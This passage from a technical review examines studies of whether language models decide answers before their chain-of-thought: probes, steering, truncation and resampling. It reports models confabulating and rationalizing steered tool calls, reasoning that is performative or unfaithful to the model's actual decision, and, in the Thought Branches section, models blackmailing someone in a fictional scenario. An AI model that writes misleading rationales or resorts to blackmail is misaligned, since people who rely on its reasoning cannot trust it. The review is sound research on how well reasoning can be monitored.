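The AUC exceeds 0.9 in 14 of the 20 pairings, but in none of those for logic, the task where reasoning helped most. Reasoning raised Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on logic from 72.4% to 83.2%. On anachronisms, its accuracy was 78.8% with or without reasoning, and reasoning made the smallest Qwen model worse. The early answer was easiest to predict where the model least needed to reason, as one would expect if reasoning sometimes helps determine the answer.

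These scores come from the best layer for each pairing, apparently chosen using the test questions, which inflates the scores slightly. With 500 test questions and scores this close to 1, the inflation must be tiny for the anachronism and social results.

The near-perfect scores also imply that the words the models sampled made almost no difference to their answers about anachronisms. The models wrote their answers at a temperature of 0.7, but the activation at the colon is the same in every run. If rerunning these questions had often changed the answer, no probe at that token could have reached an AUC of 1.000. However, the models had few words to sample. In the examples that Cox and colleagues print, the reasoning is usually a few sentences long, and sometimes its first sentence already contains the verdict.

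### Pushing the answer the other way

To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of $w$ to the activation at one layer, for every token $t$ after the prompt's last token $t_0$:

$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \alpha w, \qquad t > t_0$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it towards "no". They took questions that the model had originally answered correctly, increased the magnitude of $\alpha$ from 2 to 20 in steps of 2, and counted how many answers flipped.

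Because any large enough change to its activations can damage a model, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso repeated the experiment with random vectors of the same length as $w$ and at right angles to it. These also flipped answers, at a rate that levelled off around 50%. A model reduced to guessing on a yes-or-no question would flip its answers at about that rate, so a flip rate of 50% would mean little without this control. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an alternative abstract for the same study, puts the flip rate at over 50% of cases. In the current version, they write only that steering "often" flips answers.

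Steering along the probe direction had more effect than steering along random vectors for every model and task. The gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random vectors had less effect on these larger models. Unlike the probe condition, the random control included some questions that the model had got wrong. Those answers were presumably easier to change, so the control probably exaggerates the effect of random vectors, and the true gap may be larger than reported.

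The results differed on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. The probe still scored above 0.9 for anachronisms but did considerably worse on the other tasks. Steering flipped barely more answers than the random vectors did, even for anachronisms. Cox and colleagues speculate that reasoning models depend more on what they have written and less on the early direction.

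That may be right, but failed steering is hard to interpret. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in seven models, where probes could detect errors before the first output token but steering failed every time. The direction might be a by-product that the model never uses, or the researchers might have steered at the wrong layer or with the wrong strength. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, checked for this by also steering at the point where the model writes its answer, where a working method should succeed. This changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from their steering. A similar check would make the negative result on GPT-OSS-20B much more informative.

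### What the steered models wrote

When steering made a model answer wrongly, Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

In some transcripts, the model invented a fact that supported its new answer (confabulation). One model, steered towards "yes" on a question about Lionel Messi, wrote that he is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that followed from that. In other transcripts, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them (non-entailment). For example, Gemma 2 2B restated the given fact that limes are the cheapest fruit, then judged that same statement implausible.

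In a random sample of 200 judged transcripts, 108 had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Another 47 were confabulation, 40 were non-entailment, and the judge mistakenly labeled the other five sound. Transcripts with both faults made up a larger share when the steering was stronger. When the judge classified the same sample again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment is evidence against the idea that steering changes the answer only by changing the reasoning, since the written premises still support the old answer. But the vector was also present at the answer tokens, where it could have changed the answer directly. Confabulation shows that the vector changed the reasoning, but the answer may then have followed from the invented premise rather than from the vector's direct effect on it.

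The triangle transcript looks like non-entailment, because the model correctly derives 24 and then boxes 48. Nobody had steered that model, so the resemblance shows only that an internal push towards an answer could produce this kind of text.

### Predictable answers that reasoning can still change

Cox and colleagues also edited the reasoning without steering the activations. For each model and task, they took 50 questions the model had answered correctly. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer immediately. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits, such as adding a negation, so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges below cover the five models.

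| Task | Probe AUC | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Probes predict answers about anachronisms and social judgements with almost the same AUC, but misleading reasoning changed far more of the answers about anachronisms. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed before the reasoning "but held defeasibly". The social judgements were the closest to settled, though one model still changed 38% of them.

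Removal had its largest effect on Gemma 2 9B's answers about sports, changing 52% of them despite a probe AUC of 0.956. The model was 89.0% correct with reasoning, so losing 52% of its correct answers would leave it at most 54% correct. It got 77.8% correct when the researchers used a prompt designed to get immediate answers, so the ellipsis itself seems to have reduced its accuracy.

Logic shows the reverse pattern. Removing the reasoning changed none of Qwen 2.5 3B's 50 answers, although its probe had an AUC of only 0.690. The activation may have held the answer in a form that a single direction can't capture. Or the model may have computed the answer after the ellipsis, while processing "So the best answer is:". The probe used an activation from before those tokens, which can attend to the whole question. So a model that answers correctly without written reasoning may still not have had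 the answer by the end of the prompt.

### Whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied a model's decision about whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, when that decision comes before much longer reasoning. They gave two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, lists of tools and requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The models typically wrote several hundred tokens before acting.

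Their probe was a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each entry of the activation and outputs a probability:

$$\Pr(\text{tool call}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

At the last position before the first reasoning token, the probe's AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. It dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's early prediction matched its final prediction more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, fewer than 20%, the reasoning may have changed the decision or the early probe may have been wrong.

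To steer the model, they used a difference of averages, as Cox and colleagues did, and tested it on 100 held-out requests in each direction. Suppression pushed the model away from a tool call it would have made, and injection pushed it towards one it would not have made. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the greatest steering strength they tried.

| Model and benchmark | Suppression | Injection |
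|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Esakkiraja and colleagues summarise their results as flip rates of 7% to 79%. Vectors of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task caused no flips. This control is much cleaner than the random vectors in the study of yes-or-no questions. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues describe applying the control vectors during generation, whereas the main steering also covered the prompt.

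Steering worked less well when Qwen3-4B ran with its reasoning switched off. On When2Call, injecting the vector flipped 29% of decisions without reasoning and 62% with it. Switching reasoning off should have made little difference if the reasoning only justified a decision already made. The vector may depend on the reasoning to change the decision, or it may have more influence because the experimenter adds it at hundreds of extra tokens.

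When steering flipped the decision, the reasoning usually became longer, and in one setting it doubled in length. Two language models classified how the reasoning had changed. In 156 of the 161 injection flips on which they agreed, the reasoning either invented support for the tool call or acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. For example, when a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, the unsteered Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music, while the steered model rationalized setting the volume to 100.

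Under suppression, by contrast, two-thirds of Qwen3-4B's agreed flips on When2Call showed extra hesitation. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model's reasoning dwelt on whether the city name needed a state, and the model ended by asking for more information.

Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that written reasoning often rationalises a decision. The injection results may partly reflect the experiment's design. When no tool fits the request, a model steered into calling one can only justify the call by making something up. The result shows that these models will write such a justification, and that a person reading it would not learn that steering had caused the call. It is weaker evidence of how often models rationalise without steering.

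### The experiment that neither study ran

Cox and colleagues began steering at the first token after the prompt. Because attention runs only backwards, this left the activation at the colon unchanged, including the part the probe had used to predict the answer. Their experiment therefore shows that adding the direction later can change an answer, but not that the model used the information already present at the colon. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote, so they changed the early activation along with later ones.

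The more telling experiment would change only the activation at the last prompt token and then let the model write its reasoning and answer undisturbed. Let $\hat w$ be the probe direction scaled to length one, and let $c$ be the average value of $x \cdot \hat w$ before the opposite answer. The experimenter replaces $x$ with

$$x' = x + (c - x \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

This gives the activation a typical "no" value along the probe direction and leaves the components at right angles to it unchanged. In the two-entry example, $(3, 1)$ becomes $(0.6, 2.2)$. The size of the change comes from the data, so researchers don't have to keep increasing the strength until the output changes.

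Varying where the change is made and how the reasoning is treated would then separate the possible routes. In each row, "more flips" means more flips than a random change of the same size produces.

| Where the activation changes | Reasoning | What more flips would show |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Model writes it afresh | The early activation influences the answer |
| Last prompt token | Original text kept | Some of that influence bypasses the written words |
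| Reasoning tokens | Model writes it afresh | The direction can act after the prompt |
| Answer tokens | Original text kept | The direction favours an answer word directly |

Most of the technique already exists. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes taking an activation from a run with reasoning and using it to replace the one at the last token of a prompt that asks for a direct answer to the same question. The higher layers process the new activation, and the model then writes its response. Ma and Rui's work on rhymes includes useful controls. At the word that set the rhyme, they also tried an activation of all zeros and one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. The new rhyme almost never appeared with either, so the successful patches had not worked merely by disturbing the model.

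If the edit at the last prompt token did not change the answer, the experimenter would need to repeat it at every token after the question, in case the model uses the same information from another position.

### The model's choice or the correct answer

A probe that appears to predict the model's answer may instead be predicting the correct answer. The two are the same whenever the model is right, so only questions the model gets wrong can show which one the probe predicts.

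Activations can contain a correct answer that the model doesn't give. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on cases in which a model had chosen the wrong candidate from about 50. The probe identified the correct one with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the chance rate. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used probes to recover the first digit of the correct sum when the model's own answer was wrong. These probes may have learned to do the addition themselves, but they worked well only in deeper layers, and the numbers being added should be available earlier.

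The obvious control is to score the probe separately on the questions the model gets wrong. Neither Cox and colleagues nor Esakkiraja and colleagues report this. For the yes-or-no tasks, however, the published accuracies make a partial check possible. Imagine a probe that detects the correct answer perfectly and contains nothing else about the model's choice. Its AUC for predicting the model's answer would be

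$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{model says yes}) + \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{model says no})\big]$$

Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 67.2% of the anachronism questions correctly after reasoning. A probe that perfectly identified only the correct answer would predict the model's answers with an AUC of about 0.67 if the model erred equally often in both directions. Its AUC would be about 0.80 if all the errors were in one direction and the correct answers were evenly split. The real probe's AUC was 0.988, so it must have predicted most of the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, unless many of the "errors" were responses the researchers could not parse.

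The same reasoning applies to the other models on anachronisms and to the social task, but it is inconclusive for logic. Gemma 2 9B answered 89.6% of the logic questions correctly and its probe scored 0.878, which a detector of correct answers could easily match.

Han and colleagues tested whether a probe follows the model's answer or the correct one at positions within the reasoning. They trained the probe to predict which option Qwen3-8B would choose in four-option exam questions. On the 102 test questions that the model answered wrongly, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it clearly followed the model's choice in this setting. The result may not hold at the end of a prompt, before the model has written anything.

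Mislabelled problems would be a good test of whether a probe detects the correct answer or the answer the model tends to give. On the triangle problem, the first kind of probe would predict 24 and the second would predict 48.

### Clues in the question

Even if a probe isn't detecting the correct answer, it may be detecting some other property of the question. Suppose a model labels every sentence that mentions a brand name as anachronistic. A probe that detects brand names would predict the model's answers, including the wrong ones, even if the model had not yet determined its answer by the end of the prompt.

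Steering doesn't exclude this, because a vector that makes a sentence look as if it contained a brand name would also flip the answer. Cox and colleagues looked at which words their probe directions most promote and found "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social judgements, among many meaningless entries. They conclude that the probes detect general concepts from which the answer follows, and do not claim to have found a direction that means "my answer is A". That description seems right, though it makes "decided" a rather strong word for the result.

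This objection applies especially to the tool-calling data. Some When2Call prompts contain no tools, and a probe could correctly predict that the model makes no call by detecting their absence. For BFCL, Esakkiraja and colleagues combined two separate sets, one of requests that no available tool fits and one of simple requests that a tool can handle. A probe could do well by detecting which set a request came from.

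Neither study reports a text-only control like the one in *Why2Speak*, which the early probe barely outperformed. *Why2Speak* also scored its probes separately for each type of conversation, because mixing sources had made the early decision look more predictable than it was. Before the reasoning began, a probe could identify from the activations which of five types of conversation the model was in, with a balanced accuracy of 0.506, against about 0.29 for probes trained on shuffled labels. Apparently, the activations already represented the type of conversation, but the model had not yet decided whether to speak.

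The text-only predictor in *Why2Speak* used word frequencies, which could be considered too weak a baseline. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) uses a stronger one. It passes exactly the text the language model has seen to a modern embedding model, then trains a predictor on the resulting 3,072 numbers in the same way as on the activations. If the predictor trained on activations does better, that shows the activations are more useful than this embedding, but not that the text lacks the information, since the activations are computed from the text.

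Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a probe to predict from the first 48 tokens of reasoning whether an answer would be correct. The probe reached an AUC of 0.758 on logic questions. On another 1,164 questions, a baseline that combined simple facts about the question with the model's confidence in its words did about as well as the probe. To remove the effect of difficulty, Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, and the probe ranked the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. This comparison can't be made at the end of the prompt, because two runs on the same question have identical activations there.

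Probes can also fail to find the answer at the end of the prompt. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles that it solved 98.7% of the time with reasoning. Their probe predicted the final answer from the end of the prompt 17.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing. On exam questions with four options, it was right 26.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Before looking at the exam results, they had added an artificial answer signal to the activations, and the probe recovered it 88.2% of the time at a tenth of full strength. So the probe could detect that kind of signal, though the model could have stored its answer in some other form.

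The contrast with the yes-or-no tasks may come partly from the kind of answer being predicted. All anachronisms have something in common, so a probe can learn a direction for "impossible" from 500 examples. But "option B" means something different in every exam question, as does 48 in every geometry problem. A probe for the triangle answer would need to learn something many problems share, such as whether the model is recalling or calculating the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trains its probes on answer options and follows their predictions through long reasoning, during which an answer that was unreadable at the prompt may become readable.

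## Experiments that track, cut short or alter the reasoning

A probe at the end of the prompt can show that an answer is predictable, but not when the answer stops changing. To find out when, researchers track the answer through the reasoning, and some look for a single point where it becomes fixed.

Lanham and colleagues introduced the basic tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut a model's reasoning short or put mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. Later studies repeat these tests sentence by sentence, measure changes in the answer's probability, or let the model write a new ending from the cut.

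### One curve, several decision points

Suppose a model eventually answers 48. At each of five points in its reasoning, an experimenter stops it, makes it answer immediately, and records the probability of 48 and of the main alternative, 24. The numbers are invented, and many other answers share the remaining probability.

| Share of the reasoning written | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
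| Probability of 48 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Probability of 24 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The model's "decision point" depends on the rule the experimenter uses to find it:

| Rule | Decision point |
|---|---|
| 48 is the top answer and stays on top | 0% |
| 48 first exceeds 0.5 | 25% |
| 48 exceeds 0.5 and stays above it | 75% |
| 48 makes its largest jump | 75% |
| 48 first exceeds 0.9 | 100% |

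The probability crosses 0.5 three times, and it may cross again between checkpoints. All of these rules are defensible, but a claim that a model decided a quarter of the way through its reasoning means little unless we know which rule it is based on.

The experimenter could also let the model continue reasoning from each cut, many times over, and count how often it ends at 48. If $r_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ sentences of the reasoning, the two methods measure different probabilities:

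$$F_i = \Pr(a \mid x,\ r_{\le i},\ \text{answer now}), \qquad G_i = \Pr(a \mid x,\ r_{\le i})$$

The forced-answer curve $F$ and the resampling curve $G$ can differ widely. In the invented example about whether $17 \times 24 + 389$ exceeds 790, $F$ is 0.53 at the end of the prompt and $G$ is 0.97, because the model hasn't yet done the arithmetic that will lead it to "yes".

### Reading an answer as DeepSeek-R1 reasons

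For *Reasoning Theater*, researchers at Harvard and the interpretability company Goodfire tracked the answers of two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

A linear probe that read one token at a time predicted R1's final answer on MMLU only 31.9% of the time, averaged over positions in the text. Chance was about 28%. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't keep its current answer at every token, but updates it at particular ones. They therefore used an attention probe, which learns where to look. In its simplest form, it computes

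$$\Pr(a) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W \sum_{s \le t} \beta_s h_s\Big), \qquad \beta_s = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_s)}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q \cdot h_u)}$$

where $h_s$ is the activation at token $s$, and training sets the vector $q$ and the matrix $W$. A token with a large $\beta_s$ contributes more to the prediction. This probe was right 88.0% of the time. Its predictions were better than chance even before the reasoning began, whereas Han and colleagues' probe was near chance at the end of exam questions. The attention probe could combine information from many prompt tokens, and R1 is also a far larger model, so either difference might explain the contrast.

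The researchers compared the probe with forced answers and with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning so far and named the answer the model seemed to have chosen. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were much more accurate than the monitor early in the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers also compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. For R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

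The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of an answer but writes as if still working it out. They told the monitor not to solve the question and to give no answer if the text showed no clear preference, so the monitor measures what the model has disclosed, and the gap depends partly on these instructions. A language model that tried to solve the question might predict many of R1's MMLU answers from the prompt alone, so the gap doesn't show that R1 had already computed them.

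As a control, the researchers trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. They conclude that their real probe reads an existing answer rather than computing one. The control can't establish that, because random labels would give a probe nothing useful to learn whether it could compute answers or only read them.

Two R1 transcripts show why a probe's high confidence in an answer is hard to interpret. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one option stayed above 90%. In a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence in an answer based on Python 2 also rose to 90%. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed, so 90% confidence did not mark the decision point in the second transcript.

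Moments of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation were also more common when the model was less certain. In 215 of 522 MMLU transcripts, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. The monitor found 2.0 of these moments per 100 steps in those transcripts and 4.5 in the others. The paper's abstract says the moments occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe's predictions, which seems too strong for a roughly twofold difference. The moments also did not reliably come just before or after a shift.

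Stopping early can still save a lot of computation. On MMLU, accepting the probe's answer once its confidence reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of R1's accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The savings listed in the abstract are up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, presumably at different thresholds.

### Frequent changes and sudden jumps

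The 32% that Datta and colleagues reported for changes in Qwen3-4B's forced answer is an average over very different tasks. The answer stayed the same throughout in 97.7% of cases where the model had to choose a tool, 58.6% of multiple-choice questions and 19.4% of mathematics problems.

On the mathematics problems, the forced answer changed 7.15 times on average, often returning to its previous value within three sentences. When the researchers counted a new answer only after it had lasted for several sentences, the average fell to 1.64 changes, and the average amount of text after the last change rose from 847 tokens to 1,193. Both analyses used the same model outputs, so the counting rule alone moved the apparent decision point about 350 tokens earlier.

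Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, argue that a model's reasoning usually contains one decisive sentence. They made the model answer after each sentence, recorded its confidence in that answer, and defined the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest increase in confidence. In 3,119 transcripts from GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems, that increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, depending on the task, but only 13% to 23% through Gemma 4 26B's.

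The study excluded transcripts in which the model answered correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This makes sense for studying how reasoning helps, but it removes many of the cases where the answer might have been decided at the prompt, and it ensures that every remaining curve has a large rise. The results are good evidence that the rise is often abrupt, but they provide little evidence about how often a model decides before it starts to reason.

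Before the boundary, the model often had a confident but temporary guess. Scalena and colleagues compared separate transcripts on the same problem and found that most of these guesses recurred (median overlap 0.71). Apparently the problem itself makes the model likely to guess particular wrong answers, even if it later rejects them.

A model can also settle on a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) studied multiple-choice image questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered incorrectly, and scored the options at the same five points as in the invented curve. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option had the highest score by the halfway point and kept it. An option can have the highest score even when the model is far from certain, so the model may have been far from certain in these cases.

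A model's answer can stay the same for the second half of its reasoning even when that reasoning is sound and useful. If a model correctly works out 27 and then checks its arithmetic, the answer should remain 27. The check is useful if it can catch mistakes, but we can't tell whether it can from a transcript that contains none.

Forced answers can also be misleading because the model didn't stop reasoning on its own. In *Reasoning Theater*, forced answers were much less accurate than probes for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, perhaps because the sudden interruption was unlike the model's normal writing. A similar problem arises when a token limit cuts the reasoning off. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) first found that reasoning reduced the rate at which a model committed to a wrong answer to between 45% and 95%, depending on the condition. But in 31 of the 35 reasoning runs with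 no recorded commitment, the model had hit the limit of 1,024 tokens before answering. With a limit of 4,096, the rate was 85% to 100%, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

### Damaging the reasoning step by step

Changing a step is a more direct test of whether the answer depends on it. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on 100 examples each of bracket matching, logic puzzles with made-up words (PrOntoQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each example they corrupted one step, such as changing $15 \times 2 = 30$ to $15 \times 2 = 32$, and deleted all later steps.

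They then measured the margin $m$, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the best wrong one, scaled so that models are comparable. Their score is the percentage of the margin that the corruption removes:

$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the score is −50, which means the model favours the correct answer more strongly after the corruption.

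| Model | Brackets | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.5 | −52.5 | 61.5 |

All three models depended heavily on their reasoning for the mathematics. Gemma 2 9B got 99% of the PrOntoQA puzzles right, although corrupting its reasoning helped. The score of −52.5 for its reasoning suggests that the full reasoning affected the answer by making the correct one less likely. Ye and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was a rationalisation with no effect on the answer, but reasoning with no effect would give a score near zero.

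Gemma solved none of the bracket problems, yet a probe recovered the current nesting depth from its activations 82% of the time. Ye and colleagues see this as a gap between what the model represents and what it uses. However, the written steps state the depth ("stack depth is 2"), and the probe used the activation at the end of each step, so it may simply have detected the depth the text had just stated.

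The "faithfulness decay" in the title refers to a reasoning horizon, the step at which corruption does the most damage. Ye and colleagues place it 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning and argue that later steps contribute little, but in their results it ranges from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16. For two of the three models on PrOntoQA, the last step was the most important, so the claim about later steps doesn't apply. They also acknowledge that their design combines two changes, so a low score may mean either that the corrupted step didn't matter or that the steps before it were already enough.

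Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics, either before or after their commitment boundary. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because when they changed the earlier numbers they also removed the text after the boundary, which the model might have used to recover from the errors. Changing 50% of the numbers after the boundary changed 28% of the answers, so the later text had some influence, at least when it contained many wrong numbers.

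AttriCoT extends this kind of test from the answer to every part of the reasoning. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the prompt and the output into units, such as sentences. They remove one unit at a time and measure the change in the probability of each later unit. In the basic version, the influence of unit $j$ on unit $k$ is essentially

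$$\beta_{jk} = \log P(y_k \mid \text{all earlier units}) - \log P(y_k \mid \text{all earlier units except } j)$$

averaged over the tokens in $y_k$. Suppose (with invented numbers) that removing a line of algebra lowers the log probability of the one-token answer "24" from −0.1 to −2.3. The line's influence is 2.2, and the probability of 24 falls from about 90% to 10%. The method requires one pass through the model per unit and no new text, which makes it much cheaper than resampling.

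Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic. They removed the units ranked most influential and measured how much less likely the later text became. AttriCoT's rankings caused a larger drop than those of Thought Anchors, the closest existing method, in 19 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset. On GSM8K, its lead over the better version of Thought Anchors was 3% to 19%. The test probably favours AttriCoT because the two use nearly the same procedure.

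The influence of the prompt relative to earlier reasoning was high at first, fell, and generally peaked again 50% to 80% of the way through the output. The second peak came later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model returns to the question to check an answer it has reached, but they haven't yet tested this. On the triangle problem, such a peak could come from the model retrieving a memorised 48 from the problem statement or from it rereading the side lengths. AttriCoT removes the words themselves, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

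AttriCoT also keeps the rest of the transcript fixed, so it may rate a deleted step as important even if the model would have written that step again two sentences later.

### Letting the model write a different ending

Resampling lets the model recover in this way. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stopped models partway through competition mathematics problems and sampled 128 continuations from each point. The share of continuations that reached the correct answer is an estimate of $G$ for that answer.

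They proved that among transcripts that end correctly, this curve rises on average. Some of the rise is a selection effect, because selecting successful transcripts also selects the lucky choices that led to success. Individual curves were much less regular, and only 15% to 45% of them, depending on the model, rose without significant drops. Sharp drops often came from approaches that looked promising but failed. Sharp rises often came from insights, such as noticing that a problem was symmetric, though some large rises followed steps that looked trivial.

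In up to 20% of the successful transcripts, the curve stayed near zero until the end and then jumped. Bachmann and colleagues found that the model was nearly always guessing in these cases, sometimes openly. The written reasoning also had little to do with the answer, but the model chose it at the last moment.

Sampling 128 endings from every point takes a lot of compute. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) describes a method that takes less. It chooses where to look by finding sudden increases in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Continuations from the largest increases produced about 1.36 times as many distinct answers as those from the smallest. This helps find places where the reasoning may branch, but doesn't show which branch determines the answer.

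Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling in *Thought Branches* to find which sentences lead a model to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. They took 20 transcripts from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence. Because a model often repeats a removed idea, they kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared anywhere in the text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect, so they are better candidates for the turning point.

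They also tested whether artificial edits accurately measure how reasoning affects the outcome. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar ideas. Sentences written by hand or taken from other transcripts usually had little effect. Sentences with the same meaning sampled from the model at that point had larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely. An edit may therefore fail to change an answer because the inserted text was out of place. Cox and colleagues used misleading reasoning from another model, so their results may understate how easily an answer can change.

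Another experiment by Macar and colleagues suggests that there may be no single turning point. They gave exam questions to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, each with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose a transcript that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first few sentences of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, sampled 100 endings, and repeated this with one more sentence each time.

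The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no large jump at any one sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which facts the model recalled and whether it reconsidered. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. An early preference for 48 could affect reasoning similarly, making each stray 48 a little more likely without deciding the answer at any particular point.

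However, the researchers selected transcripts that ended with the hinted answer, so some rise would be likely even if the hint had no effect on the reasoning. They could measure the hint's contribution by running the same test on transcripts in which the model reached the same wrong answer without a hint.
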